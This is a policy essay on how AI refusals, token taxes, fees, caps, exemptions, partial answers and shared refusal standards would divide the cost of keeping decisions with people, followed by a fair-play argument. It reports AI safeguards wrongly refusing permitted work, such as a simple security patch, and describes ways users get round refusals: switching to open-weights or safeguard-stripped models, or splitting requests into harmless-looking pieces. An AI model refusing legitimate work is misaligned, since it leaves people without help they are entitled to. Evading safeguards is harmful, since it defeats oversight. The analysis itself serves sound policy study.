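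A government could also ration delegation at random. To halve total delegation, it could hold a lottery that gives each decision an even chance of a permit, regardless of how much someone would lose without one. On average, ordinary users would lose $9,000 and organisations $25,000, so ordinary users would bear 26% of the cost, the same share as under refusals with full coverage. If people could sell their permits, the 450 ordinary users without one could buy them from organisations for about 50 cents each, reducing ordinary users' total loss to about $225.

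### When organisations can get round the rule

Now suppose each organisation can pay for the same $50 workaround as before. The organisation might run a model on its own computers to avoid the fee, or open enough accounts to stay under the cap.

| Rule | Organisations' way round | Ordinary users lose | Organisations lose | Ordinary users' share | Delegations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None | $18,000 | $50,000 | 26% | 100% |
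| 60-cent fee | None | $540 | $50,000 | 1% | 99% |
| Cap of ten per account | None | $0 | $49,500 | 0% | 98% |
| Lottery for half | None | $9,000 | $25,000 | 26% | 50% |
| Refusals | $50 | $18,000 | $5,000 | 78% | 0.9% |
| 60-cent fee | $50 | $540 | $5,000 | 10% | 0% |
| Cap of ten per account | $50 | $0 | $5,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Lottery for half | $50 | $9,000 | $5,000 | 64% | 0.4% |

How many decisions stay with people depends far more on a rule's coverage than on which rule is chosen. Refusals, the fee and the cap each stop at least 98% of delegations when there is no way around them, but no rule in the table stops even 1% when there is. If a tax covering a whole country looks more effective than refusals at a single company, the difference therefore comes mostly from the tax's wider coverage.

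The choice of rule matters much more to ordinary users. Refusals cost them 33 times as much as the fee, whether or not the organisations escape, because users who pay the fee keep the help. The people who depend on those users still benefit too. The tenants' adviser who gave up rather than pay $30 for a workaround would pay 60 cents, and her tenant would still get the quicker answer.

A cap can still work despite some evasion if extra accounts are expensive. Each extra account lets an organisation delegate ten more decisions, worth $5 in all, so it would stop opening accounts if each cost more than $5.

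The ways to avoid a fee would be similar to the ways to avoid a refusal. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on *tokens*, the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that AI companies use to bill customers. The cloud companies whose computers run the models would count the tokens. If they couldn't do so reliably, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the AI company's own systems. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods are unsolved problems, and that a company could escape the tax by hosting an open-source model itself. They suggest that researchers study registries of advanced chips, which might help governments find such companies.

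To protect small businesses, the proposal would tax only AI companies with revenue above a threshold, so an organisation could also avoid the tax legally by taking its 1,000 decisions to a smaller provider.

Critics quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief expect American businesses to avoid a tax on American providers by using foreign ones. Irwin and colleagues' partial answer is to base the tax on where the customer is. A foreign company selling to an American office would then owe the same tax as an American company, though the government might struggle to collect it.

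Even so, a tax may in practice cover more than refusals do. As Faivre and Cen point out, governments already have auditors, company records and penalties for non-payment. A developer that makes its own models refuse has no power over its competitors.

### What the proposals are for

Most current proposals for taxing AI aim to raise money or protect jobs. Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, but *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that the most they can raise this way, as a share of the economy, falls towards zero as income shifts from workers to owners of capital. Korinek and Lockwood therefore look for other sources of revenue, and in their main analysis they set aside the use of taxes to change behaviour.

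They favour taxing tokens only in *final consumption*, meaning when people use them for themselves rather than when firms use them to produce something else. The reason is a standard result in economics called *production efficiency*. If a government taxes what firms use in production, firms switch to less efficient methods, and the economy produces less than it could. A tax on the finished product raises money without that waste. Irwin and colleagues also exempt business use.

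If the 60-cent fee in the example had this exemption, the organisations would pay nothing and go on delegating everything. The ordinary users would pay the whole cost, $540, and people would keep no more decisions than before. That result is acceptable for a tax meant to raise revenue efficiently, but a fee meant to protect human control has to make some firms use less AI than they would like, and the exemption is designed to prevent that. The benefits manager would pay only if the law treated a public office as a final consumer rather than a business.

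Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to *The future of tax policy* (2026), his and Lockwood's summary of the work. Anthropic had no input into the analysis, and the case for exempting business use rests on economic theory much older than the company.

Irwin and colleagues do list gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI, among four risks that a token tax might reduce. The others are government budget crises, lower living standards and global inequality. They also say that taxes on automation should remove firms' incentive to choose AI over workers, but it is hard to see how a token tax that exempts business use could do that. For an October 2026 INET Oxford seminar, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, Irwin described the tax as a way for governments to capture some of AI's economic value.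 On that view, the tax would counter concentrated power mainly by moving money, and people might still hand over just as many decisions to AI.

A bill in the US House of Representatives comes closer to discouraging delegation. Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced it in August 2026 to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) that major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and increase as unemployment rises above that level.

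Casar told the New York Times newsletter DealBook, in an interview reposted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), that he wanted to "get rid of the incentives to automate our jobs" and give workers time. His concern is jobs, but an officer who keeps her job may also keep deciding appeals. However, an office could keep all its staff and have them approve an AI system's decisions without reading them.

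The bill's starting rate is too low to change what the organisations in the example do. If they pay an AI company five cents per decision, a 2% tax would add a tenth of a cent, and they would still gain almost 50 cents on each decision. The government would need a rate of over 1,000% to stop them. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax, which would add half a cent per decision in this example. If a company is willing to pay a tax, the tax probably won't make it use much less AI.

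Other proposals also focus on money. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announces a bill that would make companies benefiting from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers and communities. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a token tax and lists checking the power of large companies as one purpose of AI taxes. A government could reduce that power without slowing the move from human to machine decisions.

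Faivre and Cen say AI taxes should discourage harm, share gains and costs more fairly, and pay for oversight. A fee on delegation would serve the first aim if lawmakers treated the loss of human decisions as the harm. But Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should put a price on every harm. A tax on discrimination, for example, could suggest that some discrimination is acceptable if a company pays for it. A fee has the same problem when the general wants an AI system to plan the arrest of a parliament, because nobody would want a 60-cent payment to make that request acceptable. Fees make sense only for requests like the benefits manager's, which would be acceptable in small numbers.

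### Revenue can work against control

In the example, a fee of 60 cents stops the organisations and raises $540, while a fee of 49 cents stops nobody and raises about $49,400. A finance minister would prefer 49 cents, but someone who wants people to keep making decisions themselves would prefer 60. The effect of the fee changes so sharply only because every organisation gains the same 50 cents per decision. If their gains differed, a rising fee would stop them gradually, but the government would still lose revenue from each one that stopped.

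The conflict could grow as AI replaces workers. Irwin and colleagues share Kulveit and colleagues' concern about rentier states, fearing that a state which raises most of its money from AI will lose its reason to look after citizens. But a successful token tax would make the state more dependent on that money. Irwin and colleagues respond that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have reasons to care about citizens. An early law might secure payments to citizens, but it wouldn't restore the influence they had when the government needed their work.

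Korinek and Lockwood discuss an earlier use of taxes on AI, with a different purpose. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that taxing technology that replaces workers can steer companies towards technology that makes workers more productive. Such a tax stops being effective once human labour has lost most of its value. A fee on delegation might have a similar limit, because an office with no trained officers left can't easily go back to human decisions, whatever the fee.

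### A flat fee and unequal incomes

A flat fee of 60 cents per decision takes a larger share of a lower income. Someone who delegates 1,000 small decisions a year would pay $600, which is 3% of a $20,000 income and 0.3% of a $200,000 income. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler warns that cheaper AI will not by itself close the gap in access, and a flat fee would tend to widen it.

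The fee also gives more weight to the time of people with higher pay. Suppose delegating a decision saves a minute and a half. That is worth 50 cents to someone who values her time at $20 an hour, so she does the work by hand rather than pay the fee. Someone who values her time at $60 an hour saves $1.50 worth of time and pays, though both may find the task equally tedious. The fee in the worked example therefore separates decisions by how much people will pay to delegate them, even though it appears to separate them by importance.

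The government would probably collect the fee from AI companies, which could pass it on in their prices. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices would drive out users who can only just afford AI. Faivre and Cen raise the same concern about low-income people and small firms that build on other companies' models. But they add that a tax on a harmful activity often works by raising its price.

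In the example, the fee would protect no decisions if AI companies absorbed it. If they absorbed even a quarter of the 60 cents, the organisations would pay 45 cents for help worth 50 cents and continue to delegate everything. The organisations would stop delegating only if the companies passed on more than 83% of the fee. When organisations pay the fee, their clients may bear the cost. If the help were worth $2 per decision, an organisation could add 60 cents to each of its 1,000 clients' bills, including those of clients who would have preferred a human decision.

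### What a cap counts

The effect of a uniform cap depends heavily on how it is defined. The cap of ten per account costs ordinary users nothing. Suppose the government instead lets everyone delegate one decision in five, like the cap on appeals offices described at the start. Ordinary users have only one decision each, so if the rule rounds down, all 900 lose their help, at a total cost of $18,000. Each organisation can still delegate 200 decisions, but together the organisations lose $40,000. Ordinary users therefore bear 31% of the cost, and 80% of delegations end.

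Governments could also base each organisation's limit on its past use, perhaps because established users would object less. Suppose an organisation that delegated 1,000 decisions last year is allowed to delegate 500 this year, and a new organisation is allowed none. If both have 1,000 decisions to make, the established one gains $250 by delegating 500 of them, and its new competitor gains nothing. The rule would also reward organisations for delegating as much as possible before it took effect.

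Such a design might be hard to avoid. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to influence an AI tax through exemptions and credits, while workers, consumers and taxpayers are numerous and poorly organised. The resulting tax could protect established companies and shift costs onto smaller ones and users. Under a cap, the same companies could lobby for a generous limit based on past use, which would be worth as much to them as a tax exemption. A uniform refusal policy could also leave the market more concentrated.

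### Paying by the token in different languages

Tokens are a poor measure of how much decision-making is delegated to AI, although a government would find them easier to count than decisions because AI companies already bill for them. An AI system could reject a benefit claim in a few tokens, whereas a careful summary to help an officer decide might take thousands. A token tax would then be much higher on the summary, even though it leaves the decision to the officer.

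The number of tokens also depends on the language. A program called a *tokenizer* splits text into tokens, and it often splits text into smaller pieces in languages that were rare in the material used to build it. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) reports that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

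Companies can reduce the gap. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it gave the example of a sentence that took 27 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi with its previous tokenizer, but 24 in English and 31 in Hindi with the new one. If a token charge came to 60 cents for a request in English, the same request in Hindi would cost $2.00 with the old tokenizer and 78 cents with the new one. Someone for whom the help was worth 70 cents would pay in English but give up in Hindi, even with the new tokenizer. These figures cover one sentence and two older tokenizers, so the gap in current models could be larger or smaller.

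Irwin and colleagues recognise the problem and propose separate tax rates by language. To equalise the tax on OpenAI's example sentence, the rate for Hindi would need to be about 77% of the rate for English. A Hindi speaker who pays by the token would still have a higher bill before tax. Irwin and colleagues are less worried about differences between companies' tokenizers, because a tax on tokens would encourage companies to use fewer of them.

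Kelly's bill uses a different unit, 10 kilobytes of data, to price "computational processing", according to a Bloomberg Tax commentary quoted in Leahey (2026). That would avoid arguments over what counts as a token, but the number of units could still vary by language. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three. If the government measured text this way, 10,000 characters would come to about one unit in English and three in Hindi.

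### Giving the money back

A government could return the money it raises from a fee. Korinek and Lockwood note that a flat tax becomes progressive, taking a larger share from people with higher incomes, when the government uses it to fund equal payments to everyone. Suppose one person spends $100 a year on AI and another spends $1,000. A 10% tax raises $110 and each person gets $55 back, so the first gains $45 and the second loses $45. This helps people with low incomes as long as they spend less on AI than others.

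Canada tried this with its carbon tax. From 2019 until April 2025, the federal government charged households for fuel in provinces that didn't have a similar system, and paid about 90% of the money back to households there. The payments depended on province and family size, so using less fuel didn't reduce them. A fuel charge without rebates tends to take a larger share of poorer households' income, because they spend a larger share of it on energy.

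Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated in 2024 that the average household in each of these provinces would get back more in payments than it paid in tax, both directly and through higher prices. Households with low incomes generally did best. The gains shrank when the Officer also counted the tax's effects on wages and investment income, and some households had a net loss. The payments did not win the tax enough support to survive, and the government ended it for consumers in 2025.

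Most of the AI proposals would spend the money in other ways. Casar told DealBook that he finds a small universal payment "dystopic" and would rather fund jobs. Kelly's trust fund would also support workers and communities. A retired person who pays more for an AI's help with her medical bills might get nothing back from either. Faivre and Cen add that unless a law reserves the revenue for a particular purpose, the government may spend it on something unrelated.

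In the worked example, equal payments to the ordinary users would return the $540 they paid, so the fee would cost them nothing. If each decision were worth $2 to the organisations, the fee would raise $60,540 without stopping any delegation. Each ordinary user would then receive about $67 and be better off than with no fee, even though people would have kept no decisions. If the organisations could avoid the fee by paying $50 for a workaround, revenue would fall back to $540, and each ordinary user would get back only the 60 cents they had paid.

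## Exemptions, partial answers and shared rules

Besides answering a risky request in full or refusing it, a developer can exempt people it trusts, answer in part, pass the request to a weaker model, or send the user to somebody else. AI companies already use the first three for cybersecurity or biology, mostly to spare innocent users. Under a rule against delegation, the same designs would sometimes have very different effects.

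### Proving who you are

*Verified access* relaxes refusals for users who prove their identity and purpose. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the skills that help a defender find a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its exemptions into three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos, a model it had previously reserved for a small group of organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak.

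| Tier | Who may apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid account | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The above, evidence of professional security testing, background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
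| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The above, authority to test such systems, a review involving the US government | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | None stated |

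Even after approval, customers who get Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days, and individuals on Anthropic's Pro plan pay extra to use it.

Large and established applicants qualify more easily. A security-testing firm can get Red Team Access with a single proof, such as recent credit for finding a published software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Individual applicants can't get this tier, though it is the one meant for *penetration testing*, or breaking into a system with the owner's permission.

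The gap is wider at OpenAI. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra. A freelancer could buy the security key, pass the identity check and still get the same refusals from that model as everyone else. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

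Some researchers win approval quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes one whom Anthropic approved in three hours, and suggests that approval depends on public work tied to a particular organisation. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a German security researcher reports winning approval with a long-running blog and public profiles as evidence. Van de Meer thinks Anthropic is right to restrict this work, even though the safeguards had interrupted a session with no obvious offensive purpose. The OpenAI forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* is by another researcher, who got instant approval from Anthropic but couldn't get individual access from OpenAI, despite passing its identity check.

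These are all professionals who can show evidence of their work. A competent person who has never published anything might be less likely to be approved, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much less likely. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, an announcement by a security company, points out that Anthropic publishes no list of members. Secure.com compiled its own list from companies that had announced their acceptance, so it omits rejected applicants and members that made no announcement. Approval rates by size of organisation don't appear to be public.

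Some people would rather switch models than apply. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a product engineer's angry account from November of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over an ID document and giving up any exemption from data retention for an application that might fail. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an *open-weights* model, which anybody can download and run. It confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

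This is one person's experience, and parts of the complaint don't match Anthropic's current terms. The target for Defense Access is two days, down from the seven business days Anthropic gave in October, and organisations that already have a data retention exemption for its most capable models can keep it. But Anthropic also says ordinary patching needs no approval, so the filter may well have refused the engineer by mistake. When that happens, an exemption scheme leaves the innocent user to do the paperwork.

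### What an exemption would do to delegation

In the worked example, suppose applying for an exemption takes two hours, worth $40, and every applicant succeeds. The 900 ordinary users each have only $20 at stake, so they don't apply and together lose $18,000. The 100 organisations would otherwise each spend $50 on a workaround, so they apply and together lose $4,000. Ordinary users' share of the burden rises from 78% to 82%, and the organisations still delegate everything.

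A simpler form wouldn't fix the scheme. If applying took 15 minutes, worth $5, everyone would apply. Ordinary users would lose only $4,500 in total, but everyone would hand over every decision they had wanted to delegate.

An identity check establishes who is asking, which isn't enough to decide who should get an exemption. In cybersecurity, it helps distinguish a defender from an attacker who would send the same request. But the benefits manager would pass any such check, since she runs a public office with a real backlog, and her request is still the kind the rule exists to stop. A developer could reserve exemptions for urgent cases, but the adviser with forty eviction hearings tomorrow can't wait two days for a decision.

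### Answering in part

Zheng and colleagues found that partial answers annoy people much less than flat refusals. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. The researchers gave participants an innocent motive for one question and a malicious one for the other. One question got a full answer, and the other got a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a suggestion of a safer topic, or a partial answer. Participants then rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration, producing 3,840 evaluations.

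The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, and partial answers second best. Yet the nine leading models in the study seldom gave partial answers. The *reward models* in the study, which are programs that score answers during training, tended to undervalue partial answers.

The ratings may make partial answers look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the participants were acting out motives and reading answers that GPT-4o had written in advance, so nobody went without help they needed. Second, the study defines a partial answer as deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that the model is withholding anything, so some participants may have been less annoyed because they didn't realise they had been refused. As with hidden restrictions, a real user might not know to look elsewhere,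 so an AI that gives a partial answer should say so.

Under a rule against delegation, the AI could still summarise each appeal, point to the relevant rules and recommend an outcome, leaving the decision to an officer. If this partial answer is worth half as much as full delegation, ordinary users lose $9,000 instead of $18,000. The organisations still pay $50 each for the workaround, so ordinary users' share of the total cost falls from 78% to 64%.

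If the partial answer is worth 95% as much, the organisations also change their behaviour and accept it, because the $25 each one loses is less than the cost of the workaround. Ordinary users lose $900 in total, organisations lose $2,500, and people formally make all 100,900 decisions.

That result depends on officers doing almost nothing. At the earlier rate of 50 cents for a minute and a half of work, the workaround's cost of five cents per decision covers only nine seconds of an officer's time, enough to click "approve" and little else. If checking the AI's recommendation takes longer than that, the workaround is cheaper for the organisation. If the workaround cost $250 instead of $50, officers could spend up to 45 seconds per decision, so partial answers protect human judgment better when refusals are hard to get around.

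### Passing the request to an older model

Since releasing Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic has passed some flagged requests to an older model. At launch, it sent Claude Opus 4.8 the requests that its classifiers associated with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, along with suspected attempts at *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. It admitted that it had made the safeguards broader than it would like, particularly in biology, because it wanted to release the model quickly.

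The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic moved requests for AI development work to the same visible system after the outcry over its hidden limits on them.

Switching a blocked request to an older model still causes some inconvenience and expense. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, and that the same safeguards may then interrupt it again. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. If a biology classifier blocks a request before any answer appears, a customer who pays by use is charged for both the blocked request and the older model's answer. Anthropic makes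 more mistakes when blocking cybersecurity requests, and it doesn't charge for those blocked before an answer appears.

Unusually, the arrangement is easier for ordinary users than for developers. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but a company using the API has to set it up, and until it does, the request stops. A large firm would probably set this up once, while a small one might discover the problem when its product fails.

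Passing a request down to an older model makes sense when the danger comes from what the newer model can do. The older model may know too little to help much with a cyberattack but enough to answer a student's question well. With delegation, the danger is that a machine makes the decision, whichever model it is. If Opus 4.8 can handle benefit appeals, it takes those decisions away from the officers just as completely as Fable would. Passing those requests down would remove nearly all of everyone's burden, but also nearly all of the protection.

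### Sending the user to someone else

Doctors who refuse to provide a treatment on grounds of conscience often have a duty to help the patient find another doctor. Britain's General Medical Council, for example, expects them to tell patients of their right to see someone else and to make sure patients have enough information to do so. The patient then loses some time but should still be able to get the treatment.

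Referral works badly when most doctors refuse, because it only helps if somebody within reach will accept the patient. About 70% of Italian gynaecologists decline to perform abortions, although abortion is legal and the law obliges hospitals to provide it. Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini compared Italian regions in *The impact of gynecologists' conscientious objection on abortion access* (2020) and found that where more gynaecologists object, women tend to wait longer and more of them travel to another region. Regions differ in other ways, so objection may not explain all of this. But waiting times and journeys also leave out any women who gave up, and travelling is hardest for people with little money or no paid leave.

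An AI that refused to decide a case could refer the user to another AI provider or to a person. Naming a willing provider would be the easiest fix for ordinary users, who would no longer need to know that providers differ. But it would also defeat the rule, because the AI would be telling users how to get around its refusal.

Referring people to human help keeps the decision with a person. Suppose a public advice service gives each of the 900 ordinary users $15 of the $20 worth of help they wanted. The users lose $4,500 in total, and their share of the burden falls to 47%. The organisations carry on as before. If each case takes half an hour of staff time, costing $10, the service costs $9,000, which moves much of the burden from users to taxpayers.

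The benefits manager would gain less from this. She already has human officers, and a referral to them would send her back to the backlog.

### One refusal rule for every provider

If every provider followed the same refusal standard, nobody could get help by changing provider. Such a standard would first need common terms, as Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for exactly the same actions, because the opening words were different.

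Linder and colleagues propose judging a cybersecurity request by its technical content and ignoring what users say about their intentions. They would rate how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it involves, how useful the answer is for defence, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This could help the students whose honest explanations seemed to count against them. But the framework lets each company decide how much risk to accept, so two providers could rate a request identically and still give different answers. A shared standard would also have to set an acceptable level of risk, and competition law may restrict what rival companies can agree without a government's involvement.

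The framework also works poorly when a user splits an attack into many harmless-looking requests, so Linder and colleagues want other safeguards to track requests over time. Tracking each user would help less with delegation, where many unconnected people and organisations make the small requests that add up.

In the worked example, full coverage most affects ordinary users who have a second assistant, because switching no longer helps them. Ordinary users' total loss rises from about $7,200, when 63% of them could switch for $1, back to $18,000. Their share of the burden falls from 59% to 26% because the organisations' losses rise by more, but each user who is refused still loses $20 worth of help and can't get it from another assistant. The market could also become more concentrated.

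A standard that covered only the popular assistants would be worse for ordinary users. Organisations could spend their $50 running an open-weights model, as the angry engineer's choice of GLM 5.3 suggests, and techtipsy points out that criminals can use versions with the safeguards removed. Compared with no shared standard, ordinary users' share would rise from 59% to 78%, and people would keep just 567 more decisions.

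Providers could soften a complete standard by letting each verified person or organisation delegate up to ten decisions. If verification costs $10, ordinary users pay it and lose $9,000 in total. Ten decisions are worth only $5 to the organisations, so they don't get verified and lose $50,000. Ordinary users bear 15% of the burden, and 99% of the decisions stay with people. But this is a cap, so the AI would no longer be judging each request separately. The providers would also have to share records of who had delegated what, or an organisation could use up its ten decisions with one provider and start again with the next.

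## Whether an uneven burden makes refusals unfair

According to the fairness case, refusals protect human control fairly because one rule applies to every request. Nobody appears to have published the argument in full, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. Everyone benefits if people keep control of important decisions, including those who do nothing to keep it.
2. Everyone who benefits owes some restraint in handing decisions to AI.
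3. Under a single refusal rule, everyone has to show the same restraint.
4. Refusals are therefore a fair way to protect human control.

Someone who doubts the gradual disempowerment argument will reject this at the start. But a person who accepts the argument can still ask why she owes other people anything for their restraint, and whether users under the same rule give up the same thing.

### Owing something to people who hold back

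The usual basis for such a debt is the *duty of fair play*, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sketched in 1955. Hart argued that people who follow rules that limit their freedom for a common purpose have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, points out that Hart's account leaves open what counts as a common enterprise, and whether the duty binds everyone who benefits or only those who take part.

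John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964. The scheme must be just and benefit its members, it must depend on all or nearly all of them cooperating, and cooperation must require some sacrifice from each of them. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without cooperating. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do their part. Arneson (2011) adds that people owe this duty to the others who cooperate, and that it can require them, up to a point, to follow a rule their conscience rejects.

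The benefits manager seems to fit this description. If other offices keep their human officers, the government still depends on people, and as a citizen she shares in the influence this gives them. If she handed her office's appeals to an AI while the other offices held back, she would benefit from their restraint without sharing the burden, like a household that waters its lawn at night during a hosepipe ban.

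The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people can't put others under an obligation by giving them benefits they didn't ask for. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day, and you have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you could still refuse to give up a day when your turn came, especially if the others had enjoyed the scheme much more than you had.

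Tosi (2015), in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, sorts recent defenders of fair play by how they answer Nozick. Some limit the duty to benefits people have knowingly accepted. That would excuse almost everyone from a duty to protect human control, because nobody can turn down the benefit of living where people still run the government. The philosopher George Klosko instead argues that some benefits, such as national defence, are so necessary that we can presume everybody wants them. Human control could qualify if losing it would leave people struggling to meet basic needs. The case is weaker if people would become richer but have less say, because some might gladly accept that.

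Klosko also requires a scheme to share its benefits and burdens fairly, much as Rawls requires it to be just. But if users owe restraint only when the burden is already fair, a defender of refusals can't argue that they are fair because users owe restraint.

### What counts as the same restraint

Economists judge taxes partly by *horizontal equity*, the principle that a government should treat people in similar positions alike. Suppose two advisers who help tenants each ask an AI system to decide which of two urgent cases to take, and it refuses both advisers. One gets the same help from a second assistant and loses $1 worth of time. The other has no second assistant and loses $20 worth of help. Both faced the same rule, but the second adviser lost twenty times as much.

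A defender could reply that equity concerns the rule, not what people manage to do afterwards. Applying a rule consistently is part of fairness, since it prevents favouritism. But treating people alike requires a standard for who counts as alike. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, draw on the legal scholar Peter Westen's point that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike for the purposes of a widget factory, but not for those of a men's basketball team.

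A rule against delegation is meant to keep decisions with people. By that standard the two advisers were alike, because each wanted to hand over one decision. The rule kept one of those decisions with a person but had no lasting effect on the other.

Ordinary users and organisations are in different positions, because each organisation wants to delegate a thousand times as many decisions as an ordinary user. If the danger comes from the total number of decisions delegated, organisations should presumably hold back more. In the original worked example, only the ordinary users hold back.

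The premise that everyone accepts equal restraint is therefore false when some users can get around the refusals. All users face the same rule, but fair play is about what people give up, and the organisations that can get around the refusals still delegate as much as before. Under full coverage the premise is true, because nobody delegates anything.

### When other people escape

A defender might answer that a user who was refused has no complaint just because others got through. Ernest van den Haag, a professor of jurisprudence, used this kind of argument to defend the death penalty. By his figures, the United States had about 20,000 homicides in an average year, fewer than 300 death sentences and at most thirty executions. Critics said that which murderers were executed depended partly on race and luck.

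In reply, van den Haag (1986) argued in *The Ultimate Punishment* that this would not make any of those executions unjust. Guilt is personal, so a murderer who deserves to die still deserves it when another murderer escapes, even if the courts chose between them by lottery. On this view, the injustice is that the others got away, and the remedy is to punish more of them.

The philosopher Stephen Nathanson disagrees. Stichter (2014), in *The Structure of Death Penalty Arguments*, recounts Nathanson's example of three students caught plagiarising, only one of whom the teacher punishes. Nathanson thinks the teacher treats that student unjustly, even though the student deserved the punishment. If the teacher can't punish all three, it would be better to punish none.

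Critics call abolishing a penalty because it is applied arbitrarily "levelling down". They point out that courts would impose the next most severe punishment just as arbitrarily, so Nathanson's reasoning might lead to abolishing all punishment. In *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?*, Nathanson (1985) answers that arbitrariness matters most when a penalty is as severe as death and doesn't seem necessary for public safety.

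By that reasoning, an uneven pattern of refusals matters much less than an uneven pattern of executions, because losing $20 worth of help is a mild burden. But van den Haag's argument is much weaker when applied to refusals, because it depends entirely on the guilt of the person punished. He calls maldistribution between the guilty and the innocent unjust by definition. The benefits manager and the students defending computer networks had done nothing to deserve losing the help, so a defender of the refusals can't rely on his argument.

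Nathanson also argues that if courts can't reliably tell who deserves to die, they shouldn't execute anyone. An AI system often can't tell a defender from an attacker either. But a false refusal does far less damage than a false execution, so these errors are a reason to reduce false refusals and give users some way to appeal, but hardly a reason to stop refusing altogether.

Under fair play, people owe restraint in return for other people's restraint. A defender of the refusals could argue that the manager owes it whatever other offices do, just as someone who owes a bank $20 still owes it when another borrower defaults. But if the large organisations all delegate freely, they have given her nothing to repay. She may still owe something to the people who didn't delegate their decisions, although most of them held back only because an AI refused them too.

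Levelling down also has a smaller downside here. On van den Haag's view, some murderers no longer get what they deserve when a state stops executing them, but nobody escapes a deserved punishment when an AI system stops refusing ordinary users. The loss is that people no longer make 900 decisions they would otherwise have made, and how much that matters depends on what the refusals were achieving.

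### Refused by chance

Refused users might call their burden unfair because it fell on them by chance, because it falls mainly on people who already have less, or because it protects nothing. Each of these complaints can be right when the others are wrong.

Chance can matter a great deal, as when a Claude model's refusals depended on which of two options came first. *Treating Broome Fairly*, by Piller, explains the philosopher John Broome's theory of when chance is fair. Broome holds that fairness requires treating equal claims equally. A *claim* is a reason to give someone a good because you owe it to her, and needing the good doesn't always give her a claim to it. In Piller's example, you need an onion for dinner, but very few people, if any, owe you one.

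By that test, a user usually has no claim on a company's help beyond what she has paid for. But suppose a country could safely delegate only half of the 100,900 decisions in the worked example. Safe delegation would then be scarce, and everyone who wanted to delegate could plausibly claim a share.

On Broome's theory, the perfectly fair option in this situation is to give nobody anything, because equal claims then get equal treatment. Refusals with full coverage would be perfectly fair by this standard, although they would waste 50,450 safe delegations. A lottery is less fair because some people win and others lose, but it gives everyone the same chance. Broome treats waste as a separate moral consideration that can outweigh fairness.

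Competitors may even prefer that a resource go to waste. In another of Piller's examples, two firms would each rather that neither got a public resource than risk the other getting it. Two advice companies might likewise prefer that neither could delegate work to AI, if whichever one could would undercut the other.

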